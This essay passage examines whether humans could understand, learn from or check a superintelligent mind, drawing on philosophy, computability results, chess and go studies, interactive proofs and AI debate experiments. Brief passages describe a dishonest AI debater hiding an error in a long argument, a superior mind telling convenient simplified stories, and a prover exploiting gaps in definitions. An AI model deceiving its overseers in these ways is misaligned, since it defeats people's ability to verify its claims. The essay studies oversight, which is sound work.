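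The fifth step is much weaker than the other five. The philosopher John Searle attacked a similar claim in 1980 with a thought experiment about a man locked in a room. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man knows no Chinese, but he has an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to pass back. By following it, he carries out the whole computation and gives answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding either the questions or his answers.

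Many philosophers reply that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook and notes does. Searle rejected this, but even if it is right, it doesn't help the universality argument, because someone who worked through a superior mind's thoughts on paper would be in the man's position. The mind simulated on paper might understand those thoughts, but the person doing the working still wouldn't.

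Step 5 also counts too much as understanding. Some universal Turing machines have fewer than thirty rules, which a patient child could learn to follow. The argument implies that, with enough time and paper, that child could understand general relativity without ever learning what mass is. Understanding, in the ordinary sense, involves more than producing the right symbols. A person who understands an idea can say why it matters, notice when it doesn't apply, connect it with other things she knows and rebuild part of it after forgetting it.

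Deutsch bases his case on people's ability to create explanations, rather than to follow rules. A laptop is as universal as a person in Turing's sense, but he wouldn't call it a universal explainer. He thinks people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and he believes there is no limit to what they can explain this way. His account of understanding is more plausible than one based on rules, but Turing's result no longer supports his conclusion. Turing proved that one machine can imitate all the others at computing, but nobody has proved anything comparable about explaining. It therefore remains a conjecture that humans have the full ability and that other minds could only have it faster or with more memory.

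### Thirty-two million years

"Enough time and paper" could also mean far more time than a human life. Suppose a superior mind reaches a conclusion by a computation of 10^15 steps, which a machine could finish in one second at 10^15 steps a second. A person doing one step a second without sleeping would need 10^15 seconds, or about 32 million years. If she made one slip in every million steps, she would make a billion slips.

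Eight billion people could finish the work in about a day and a half if it splits into equal parts that they can do in any order. The extra people don't help if each step depends on the one before.

Whether such a limit amounts to a difference in kind depends partly on how "difference in kind" is defined. Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that in practice it does. He points to a hierarchy in the theory of computation, where simpler types of machine can't recognise some patterns that more complex types can. For instance, a machine with a fixed amount of memory can't check whether brackets match if they can be nested to any depth. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, and a machine that held a trillion would seem to us to have no limit. He concedes that people would belong to the same class as superintelligent machines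 if they had infinite time.

The concession matters less than it seems to, because nobody has infinite time or paper. Strictly speaking, no person or computer is a universal Turing machine, since all have finite memory. We are therefore comparing two finite things, one much larger than the other. An explanation that takes 32 million years to follow is useless to someone who has to decide this week whether to approve a superior mind's plan.

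But the length of a computation is a poor guide to how hard its result is to understand. Charlesworth describes a program of fewer than two dozen lines that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the theorem is true, the program never stops, so running it could never prove the theorem. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and other mathematicians can read his proof. The first proof of the Four Colour Theorem, however, relied on a computer to check many separate cases. Mathematicians can follow its general plan, but they have to trust the computer for the rest.

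What a superior mind knows might or might not be possible to shorten. Yampolskiy argues by counting that some of it must resist shortening. There are eight strings of three binary digits and only seven shorter ones, including the empty string, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter description. The same holds for strings of any length. If every decision corresponds to such a string, some decisions have no complete explanation shorter than the full record of how the machine reached them. This is correct, but a string that nobody can shorten has no pattern. A superior mind could store more such strings than we can, but it could not understand them any better.

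### A ceiling on learning

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist John Storrs Hall moves the question from computing to learning. He uses "universality" to mean a level of ability at which a learning system can keep improving itself without limit. He asks whether any mind could have this ability and whether humans have it.

He starts with the case against. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but they will never build a machine as clever as a chimpanzee, however long they try, and people too settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world after childhood. Programs meant to improve themselves had always stopped improving after a while (this was the record up to 2007, and it is much weaker evidence today). There is also a theoretical objection that a learner must favour some patterns over others to generalise from examples at all. The more strongly it favours them, the faster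 it learns, but the narrower the range of things it can learn.

On the other side, Hall points to how differently humans and chimpanzees have fared despite their similar genes. He counts about 100,000 chimpanzees, roughly the number of humans born every eight hours. He thinks such a large gap requires a difference in kind, and that a general, unlimited ability to learn would explain it. But an ability that was much greater and still limited would explain it too.

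Hall finds the argument from the scientific community most compelling. An individual remembers slowly, gets set in their ways and dies. Science outlives its members, and because scientists favour different patterns, the community can try many of them until one fits. Alfred Wegener defended continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field, and other scientists eventually accepted it. Hall sees no upper bound on what science can learn in the long run, and concludes that copies of a machine able to match one human could form a community with the same power. Such machines might be faster and hold more information, but they would differ from us in quantity rather than quality.

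This is good evidence that groups overcome many of their members' limits, but not that they overcome all of them, because progress can continue forever while some gaps remain. Someone counting upwards in even numbers can go on forever without reaching seven. A scientific community with a blind spot could also keep making discoveries forever, and its history would look much like ours.

### Cognitive closure

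The philosopher Colin McGinn believes that there are things human minds can't understand. In a 1989 paper, he called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property. A rat's mind may be closed to properties that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's mind to properties that we can grasp. A property can be real and natural even if a mind is closed to it.

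McGinn's main example is whatever links the brain to consciousness. We know consciousness through introspection and the brain through perception, and neither shows us both. He argues that theorising won't reveal the link, because the concepts we introduce to explain what we perceive in the brain will also be physical. If he is right, another mind might find the link quite simple, but we still couldn't understand it.

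The linguist Noam Chomsky argues from biology that human understanding may have limits. He distinguishes problems, which we have some idea how to tackle, from mysteries, which may be beyond our abilities. Rats can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a turn at every prime number. Human beings are organisms too, and it would be surprising if evolution had equipped us, alone among animals, to understand everything. Chomsky thinks the inborn structure that lets a child pick up a language so quickly must also limit what else we can learn.

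Maarten Boudry, Michael Vlerick and Taner Edis answered this in *The End of Science?* (2020). They distinguish building an accurate scientific representation of something from having an immediate, intuitive grasp of what it describes, two abilities that discussions of closure tend to conflate. People can have the first without the second. Hall's example of four-dimensional objects illustrates this well. Nobody can visualise one, but mathematicians can represent them, predict their properties and get better at it with practice.

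Boudry, Vlerick and Edis also object that arguments from biology consider only the unaided brain. People think with notation, instruments, computers and one another, and they can combine these aids in endless ways. Anyone who claims a problem is beyond us should therefore show that no combination of aids would bring us closer to solving it. Sullivan had made related points in the messages by Finney and colleagues. He called paper an important cognitive enhancement and doubted that anyone could design a modern chip without the help of earlier chips. He had also heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, though companies produce both.

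A group can understand something too complex for any one person. In an aircraft project, one engineer understands the wing, another the engine, and a third how the parts fit together. Humanity might understand a superior mind's design in the same way, although each person would have to trust others for most of it. It is less clear that a group could understand a concept that none of its members can grasp, since goldfish, for example, could not learn algebra by working together.

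Neither side can easily prove its case. To prove that a particular truth is beyond us, somebody would have to state it, and anyone who could state it would already have some grasp of it. Sullivan held that all healthy humans and other thinking beings can comprehend the same things, but he noticed that if he was wrong, he might never know. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis place the burden of proof on those who say a problem is beyond us. That is reasonable for any given scientific problem, and McGinn's argument that we can't explain consciousness doesn't clearly meet the burden. But some truths may be beyond us even if nobody can prove it.

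### What Charlesworth proved

The best known attempts to prove mathematically that human minds have limits use Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some truths of arithmetic. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, explains why this result doesn't carry over to people. In a standard formal system, a single contradiction lets you prove everything, including that 0 = 1. Gödel's result therefore applies to human reasoning only if people reason solely by formal rules and never contradict themselves, and experiments give evidence against both assumptions.

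His own Comprehensibility Theorem avoids them. It concerns the halting problem, the task of telling whether a given program eventually stops or runs for ever. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. The theorem has these ingredients:

- *A* is an agent, which can be a person, a machine or a group. Mathematically, it is any function that takes some numbers (coded questions) to numbers (coded answers). It can make infinitely many mistakes.
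- *S* is a program that takes halting problems as input. It may answer wrongly or not at all, but any answer it gives must be an attempt to settle the problem.
- *F* is the formal system in which *A* writes its proofs. It contains ordinary arithmetic and certain extra true axioms, and it proves no false statements of arithmetic.

The theorem then states that if *A* can correctly deduce certain facts about the correctness of *S*, *A* can also correctly deduce that *S* lacks *A*'s ability to solve halting problems. "Correctly deduce" has a demanding four-part definition. For every program *P*, *A* must be able to prove whether *S* gives a wrong answer about *P*, and to prove what answer *S* gives wherever *F* contains such a proof. *A* must also be able to prove that all of *S*'s answers are attempts to settle the problem it received. Finally, *A* must be able to combine these results with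 the extra axioms in up to three simple logical steps.

The proof uses *S* to construct a program *S′* that asks *S* whether *S′* halts, then does the opposite. If *S* answers that *S′* halts, *S′* runs for ever, and if *S* answers that it runs for ever, *S′* halts. If *S* never answers, *S′* also runs for ever. *S* therefore can't give the right answer about *S′*. But *A* can prove whether *S* answers wrongly. If it does, *A* works out which answer *S* gave and chooses the other. If it doesn't, *S* must have given no answer, because any answer would have been wrong, so *A* concludes that *S′* runs for ever. In both cases, *A* solves a halting problem that *S* can't.

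Suppose that *S* settles every halting problem that *A* can settle, either because it simulates *A* exactly or because it is better at the task. Then the theorem's conclusion is false, so *A* can't meet all four conditions. No agent can have this kind of complete deductive knowledge of a program that is at least its equal at settling halting problems.

The theorem's conditions are much stricter than ordinary understanding, so it doesn't prove that we couldn't understand a superior mind. Anyone can quickly understand a program that answers "halts" to every question. But to meet the first condition, *A* must be able to prove, for every program, whether the answer "halts" is wrong, which amounts to solving the halting problem. If human abilities are computable, no human satisfies the theorem's conditions even for this one-line program.

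Charlesworth used the word "understand" when he first published the theorem in 2006, but removed it from the statement in 2014 for clarity. To draw a conclusion about understanding as well as deduction, he adds an assumption from the computer scientist Donald Knuth that a person doesn't really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. From this he argues that no agent can fully comprehend itself. In his 2019 article, he uses a later theorem to conclude that either human cognition isn't computation or it has a blind spot about itself, or both. He applies this to any finite group of people as well as to individuals, so teamwork doesn't remove the blind spot. He also applies it to any other real-world entity, so a superior mind that works by computation would have a blind spot about itself too.

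### Yampolskiy's use of the theorem

Yampolskiy cites the Comprehensibility Theorem to support what he calls the incomprehensibility of AI, the claim that no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions an intelligent system makes. He infers from Charlesworth's point about self-comprehension that a system that doesn't comprehend itself couldn't explain itself either.

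The inference fails for particular decisions, as one of his own examples shows. A chess program might explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. That explanation is accurate, and a person can check it. Neither producing it nor checking it requires knowing how the program works.

Yampolskiy's other arguments depend mostly on his standard of complete accuracy. In one, a bank's neural network weighs a hundred facts about a loan applicant. She learns nothing useful from a list of all hundred with their weights, and a list of the two most important leaves out 98 that also counted. This is a real difficulty for her, especially if the two facts alone would have led to a different decision. But people seldom need a complete explanation. A patient whose doctor tells him he fainted from dehydration understands why he fainted and what to do about it, even though the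 doctor has left out nearly all the physiology.

He also argues that we could never fully understand some possible minds, because a human mind has a finite number of states and they have far more. That would follow if understanding something required a separate mental state for each of its states, but someone can understand long multiplication without having a separate thought for every pair of numbers.

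He argues more persuasively from the way adults explain things to children. Adults who tell a small child where babies come from have to simplify heavily, and some say that storks bring them. A superior mind talking to us might face a wider gap, and we would have trouble telling a fair simplification from a convenient story. Experiments can partly answer the practical question of how well people can learn from stronger minds and check what they hear.

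### Knowing what it would be like

Bostrom argued in 1998 that even a complete and intelligible theory of a superior mind might leave something out. For example, if we knew that the future would contain as much pleasure as possible, we might still be unable to work out what physical arrangement of matter would produce it. And if someone told us the arrangement, we might have no intuitive idea of what such extreme bliss would feel like.

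The first kind of ignorance is a gap in our calculations, and better science or faster computers might fill it. The second would probably remain, just as the blind patient doesn't know what seeing is like however much optics she learns. An operation can give her sight, but having a posthuman experience might require a different brain. (Whether people could change their own minds so far, and would still be themselves afterwards, is another matter.)

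In his message of 19 September, Vinge described the distributed computer systems of the day, in which processes come and go, and imagined systems where some of these processes had the power of a human mind or more. He worried that the idea of a lasting self might then break down. We can describe such a system from outside, and perhaps predict how quickly it would work or how much energy it would use. But we imagine other people's lives by putting ourselves in their place, which assumes that there is one person there with one continuing point of view.

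This need not stop us from predicting what posthumans do, as Bostrom said, but it makes it harder to judge whether their world would be good. If most of that world's value lies in experiences we can't imagine, a person deciding today whether to help bring it about could forecast it accurately and still not know how much to want it.

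## Learning from stronger minds and checking their claims: the evidence

Chess programs have outplayed every human for about twenty years. Programs for go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, overtook the best professionals in 2016. In these games, at least, researchers can test whether people can learn what a stronger player knows.

### Teaching grandmasters a program's ideas

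Because AlphaZero taught itself chess, it never picked up human habits. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the program for ideas that human players lacked and then tried to teach them. They assumed that each idea, or "concept", corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, the long list of numbers that it computes for every position. They worked in four steps:

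1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart in strength, preferred different moves. Such positions tend to involve ideas that the program learned late in training.
2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. For each concept they looked for a list of weights *v*, most of them zero, such that *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at every step, where *z*⁺ is the network's activity in the chosen line and *z*⁻ its activity in a rejected one. The list then picks out something that the chosen line has more of. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.)
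3. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter for teachability removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
4. They kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed another 27.1 per cent of what remained.

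Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts survived. Four of the world's best players then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after it |
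|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, waited for a black pawn to attack it, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the black king's position. In one continuation, White can then safely give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones afterwards.

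Nobody told the players what the concepts were. The method produces examples rather than descriptions, and Schut and colleagues admit that their own descriptions of the concepts may be incomplete. If the grandmasters did learn something, they learned it by studying good examples, as an apprentice does.

The evidence is thin, though. The study had only four players and no comparison group that did the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Some of the gain may come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second set. Schut and colleagues also mention priming, meaning that a player who has just seen a dozen strange solutions may start looking for strange moves in general. The scoring could also miss some learning. The study's first version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different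 one.

Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The published average gain is 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which is hard to reconcile with the published one, so the result is less certain than the published error suggests.

The filtering matters even more than the sample size for the question of what humans can understand. Many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but the filtering would also have removed any concept that couldn't be taught by example. The study gives some reason to think that people can learn part of what a superhuman player knows, but it can't show how large that part is.

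### What go professionals learned

Much more evidence comes from go, where professional players all faced a stronger player from a known date. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used the superhuman program KataGo to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Each move's score was 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it lost relative to KataGo's choice. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in March 2016 and other superhuman programs followed in 2017.

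Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. In each game, Shin and colleagues marked the first move that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played. Before superhuman programs appeared, these novel moves were on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6, which nearly closed the gap.

Several checks suggest that the professionals learned something general and did more than memorise the machines' moves. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too. Quality also rose after move 20, by which point 99 per cent of games have entered a sequence with no precedent. It rose even in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommendation, where a memorised sequence would not help. These checks don't establish that novelty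 caused the improvement, a question Shin and colleagues leave open.

How much people learn from a stronger machine seems to depend on what it shows them. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examines 1.3 million moves by Korean professional Go players. After March 2016, players could study AlphaGo's games but saw only its moves. From October 2017, they could run open-source programs that also displayed the winning chances of alternative moves and the replies the program expected. Human play moved clearly closer to the machine's standard only in the later period. The paper concludes that people learn more from a machine's reasoning than from its actions. That may be right, but the open-source programs also let players analyse any position they chose, and by then players had had eighteen more months to adapt.

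Other evidence suggests AlphaGo was less of a turning point. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fates of different parts of the board depend on one another. Modern professionals leave more of these dependencies unresolved than their predecessors did, but the rise began around 2008, when programs were still weaker than professionals. Human error rates still climb as unresolved fights accumulate. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), which studies four centuries of go openings, describes the disruption from superhuman programs as modest and short-lived.

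Learning from one strong teacher may also make people more alike. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports that online chess players, as a group, played less varied openings as AI analysis increased. Hall's argument that science can learn without limit relied on scientists favouring different patterns. A community in which everyone consults the same machine might improve quickly but lose some of that variety.

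What people learn from a machine can also persist after the machine is gone. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) paid 1,155 people to collect points by choosing ten moves through a network of links. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. The participants formed thirty populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the first-generation players were machines. Each player in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to imitate.

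Of the 600 participants in the all-human populations, only one discovered the strategy. In nine of the fifteen mixed populations, human players used it in every generation after the machines had gone, and it died out in the other six. About 30 to 50 per cent of the later players in mixed populations could state the strategy in words, which means many of them were doing more than copying.

But the strategy "lose a little now to win more later" takes one sentence to explain. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery changes human practice only if people would rarely find it themselves, can pass it on, and can see that it works better. They contrast such discoveries with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level but has not yet given people new intuitions about them. People who use such a program need a way to check answers they can't learn to produce.

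### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose someone asks you to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,022,117. You could try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, but you would try 168 prime numbers before reaching one that works. If a stronger mind tells you that the answer is 1,009 × 1,013, you can check it with one multiplication, without knowing how that mind found it.

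The gap between the work of finding a number's factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, using computing time equal to about 2,700 years on a single processor core. Its two factors have 125 digits each, so a person could check the answer with a pencil by doing 15,625 single-digit multiplications and many additions, which might take a week or two. Nobody has proved that factoring has to be hard, but no one has published a fast method for ordinary computers.

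This only works when the answer comes with evidence that is easy to test. If a superior mind claims that you can colour a certain map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match, it can show you the colouring. It has nothing comparable to show for the claim that no such colouring exists, and checking every possibility yourself would mean going through about 5 × 10^47 colourings for a map of a hundred countries. Many of the claims we would most want to check are negative ones like this, such as the claim that a plan has no disastrous side effect.

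### Questioning a stronger prover

In the 1980s, computer scientists found that a weak checker can do much better if she can ask questions. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions an untrusted prover who may have unlimited power.

A standard illustration uses a colour-blind verifier and two balls that look identical to her. The prover claims that they have different colours. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but he can only guess if they are the same, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the verifier can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference and still has no idea what the colours look like.

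A central technique for checking harder claims is the *sum-check protocol*, which tests a claimed total without adding up all the terms. For example, a prover might claim to know the total of the values of p(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy when x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the true total is 9.

1. The prover adds up over y alone and sends the result as a formula in x. An honest prover sends p(x, 0) + p(x, 1) = 5x + 2.
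2. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and checks that the results add up to the claimed total: 2 + 7 = 9.
3. She picks a random value for x, say 40. The formula gives 202, so the prover must now show that p(40, 0) + p(40, 1) really is 202.
4. He sends p(40, y) = 122y + 40. She checks that 40 + 162 = 202, picks a random value for y, say 7, and gets 894 from his formula. She then works out p(40, 7) from the original formula, which also gives 894.

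Now suppose the prover falsely claims a total of 10. He has to send a wrong formula in step 1, for instance 6x + 2. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so his formula almost certainly gives a wrong value at the random x (242 instead of 202 when x is 40). He must then send another wrong formula to defend that value, and the verifier's own calculation at the end will almost certainly expose him. A sum over a hundred variables has about 10^30 terms, but the same procedure needs only a hundred rounds.

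In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved how far such questioning can go. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, states that two classes of yes-or-no questions are the same:

- IP contains the questions for which a prover can convince the verifier of a true "yes" with high probability, while no prover can convince her of a false one except with low probability. Her working time may grow only as a fixed power of the question's length.
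- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer could answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it took.

PSPACE includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a suitably limited number of moves. In principle, then, a conversation far too short to describe the winning strategy could make a spectator almost certain that one exists. The theorem also implies that a single prover can't establish anything outside PSPACE in this way.

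This method works only under strict conditions. The most important is that somebody must state the claim precisely enough to turn it into a formula like p. "White can force a win within this many moves" is precise enough, but "this plan would be good for humanity" is not. We could define "good", but the proof would then be about our definition, and a clever prover might exploit whatever the definition left out. The prover must also not know the verifier's random choices before committing to an answer. Finally, the honest prover may need far more computing power than any physical machine has, so a superior mind could know that a claim is true and still be unable to prove it by this method.

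### The mathematics of 2026

Checking is most likely to work in mathematics, because mathematicians are used to stating claims precisely. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and most results took about three hours of computing at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service.

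Some of the claims concern famous problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately, and a solution to the free group factor problem, which mathematicians have worked on since the 1940s. Mathematicians had not confirmed these results when OpenAI released them, and reviewing work of this importance usually takes months or years.

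According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42 per cent of the main results also had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof against fixed rules. The checking program can be small and simple however powerful the mind that found the proof. But a person still has to confirm that the statement written in Lean means what mathematicians intended. In Lean's standard mathematical library, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a theorem about fractions can cover cases that a reader would expect it to leave out. For results without a Lean version, readers depend on human experts. In February, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such research-level proofs "is hard to establish without expert review".

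The first corrections came within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised fourteen others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These seventeen manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the collection, but that figure covers only problems found almost at once, so it is a poor guide to how many errors remain. The early record contains a few clear rejections and no independent confirmation of the famous results.

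Even a flawless Lean proof can show that a result is true without showing why. For example, however many odd numbers you add, starting from 1, the total is a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A short piece of algebra proves this, and someone could check each line without seeing why the squares appear. The reason is easier to see with coins. You can grow a single coin into larger and larger squares by adding L-shaped borders, which need 3 coins, then 5, then 7, because each border needs two more than the one before. Anyone who sees this understands why the rule holds and can start asking what happens with cubes.

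Mathematicians have asked whether the model's proofs offer this kind of understanding, and Mint reports doubts about whether they are clear enough for other people to follow the reasoning and build on it. One sign of understanding would be that people use a proof's ideas to prove something else. In May 2026 one of OpenAI's models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that this has already inspired further work. If so, the proof contained ideas that people could use. It is too early to tell whether the October manuscripts do too, and OpenAI has promised to fund workshops where researchers can study them.

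### Two machines before a weaker judge

Most of what we would want to ask a superior mind can't be stated in Lean. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a weaker judge decides who is right. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. They showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power could in principle settle any question in PSPACE.

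Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether debate helps a judge find the truth when the debaters know more, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, either a weaker model or a person, saw only the debate, in which software marked the quotations that came from the text. Model judges picked the right answer 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent. Without the story or any debate, they scored 48 and 60 per cent, when guessing would give 50. Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive, which is encouraging because persuasive debaters could have misled them.

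However, these judges lacked only the text. They could have understood the story if they had been given it, and they could use genuine quotations to check some of the claims. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) included tasks such as mathematics and logic, where a weaker model judged the debate after seeing the same question as the debaters, but was less able to answer it. Debate worked better than hearing from a single adviser who had been told which answer to defend. But on tasks where the judge already had all the information, debate gave no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Those tasks are closer to our position with a superior mind, which might tell us everything it knows and still be better at working out what follows.

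Debate can also fail when both debaters are far more capable than the judge. Beth Barnes and Christiano described the problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater presents a long argument that contains a mistake, and neither debater knows where it is, though the honest one is sure that the conclusion is wrong. If the argument has a thousand steps and the judge has time to examine one, she has one chance in a thousand of picking the step that fails.

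## Whether humans could read and revise their own source code

A judge who can check only one step in a thousand might try to become a better judge. If people could learn how their own minds work and improve them, a superior mind's knowledge might be beyond their reach only for a time. A program's source code is the text that programmers write and edit, and some writers also use the term for the information that determines how a human mind works.

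Different writers have supplied different parts of this argument. The novelist Greg Egan, in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), holds that humans have already crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any being that has mastered abstract reasoning, which is a version of the universality claim. A pseudonymous blog post, *The quantum leap intelligence problem* (2009), credits Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* with a similar view and adds that posthumans will have taken a path that we can follow. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, describes people who edit their own genes, become cleverer and use the extra intelligence to edit them again. Put together, the argument runs like this:

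1. A finite amount of information fixes how a human mind works.
2. People can read that information.
3. They can understand it well enough to find changes that would make the mind more intelligent.
4. They can make those changes.
5. The improved people can do the same again, and the improvements don't run out below the level of a superior civilisation.
6. So no level that a superior civilisation has reached is permanently out of human reach.

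The argument matters most if Egan is wrong. If human minds as they are can't grasp some ideas, revised ones might.

Its conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because reaching a level is different from catching up. Suppose two civilisations each double their abilities every ten years and one started fifty years earlier. The later one will eventually reach every level the earlier one has passed, but it will always have only one thirty-second of the other's ability.

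### Can a mind contain its own description?

One objection would defeat the argument's third premise. To understand itself completely, a mind would have to contain a complete description of itself. That description would be part of the mind, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end, which no finite mind could hold.

The regress looks unavoidable, but programmers get round it routinely. A program that prints its own complete text is known as a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The trick also works in English:

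Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction above reproduces it exactly. The instruction contains only half of itself, in quotation marks, and a rule for producing the whole from that half. In the 1940s von Neumann designed a self-copying machine on the same principle, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Living cells were later found to work in a similar way. A cell uses its DNA as instructions for making proteins, and when it divides it also copies the DNA letter by letter without interpreting it.

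In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene had proved something more general, now known as the recursion theorem. Let *t* be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and an input *x*. Then there is a program *r* such that, for every *x*,

r(x) = t(r, x).

On the left *r* is running, and on the right *t* is working on the text of *r*. The proof takes three steps:

1. For any program *p* that takes two inputs, let fill(*p*) be the program that takes *x* and runs *p* on the pair (*p*, *x*). In other words, it gives *p* its own text to work on.
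2. Let *a* be the program that takes a pair (*p*, *x*) and computes *t*(fill(*p*), *x*).
3. Let *r* be fill(*a*). Given *x*, it runs *a* on (*a*, *x*), which computes *t*(fill(*a*), *x*). But fill(*a*) is *r*, so the result is *t*(*r*, *x*).

If *t* counts the characters in a program, *r* prints its own length. If *t* outputs a version of a program without its slow routines, *r* outputs a faster version of itself. In general, if a computer can compute something from a program's text, there is a program that can compute it from its own text.

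### Having the text and predicting the behaviour

A program that can read its own source code still can't always predict what it will do. Charlesworth's proof used a program that does the opposite of whatever is predicted of it, and the same method works here. If a program predicts whether it will answer "yes" or "no" and then gives the other answer, the prediction is either wrong or never finished. Running a copy of itself from the start won't help, because the copy reaches the same point and starts running another copy. A separate machine can easily predict the answer if it runs the program faster and keeps the result to itself. Self-prediction is difficult because the program has to predict its answer before it has finished, when the prediction can affect what it does.

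Improvement doesn't require that sort of prediction. A programmer who discovers that her program sorts a million names by comparing every possible pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons, can replace that routine with one that takes about 20 million. She doesn't know which names anyone will ever sort, and she doesn't need to, since both routines put any list in the same order. (Revisions to a mind seldom come with such a neat guarantee, and whether they could is a question of its own.)

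The recursion theorem shows that a program can obtain a complete description of itself without an infinite regress, but it doesn't show that anyone can understand a human mind. A system can contain its own description without understanding it, as nearly every cell in the body does with its copy of the genome.

A mind can also be understood by minds other than itself. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that a group can understand what no single member does. Ten thousand specialists might each come to understand a small part of one volunteer's brain. None of them would need to contain a description of himself, so the self-reference disappears. Hanson also suggested that the typical individual in a future society might be much simpler than a human, in which case humans living there would be better able than most to understand the systems around them.

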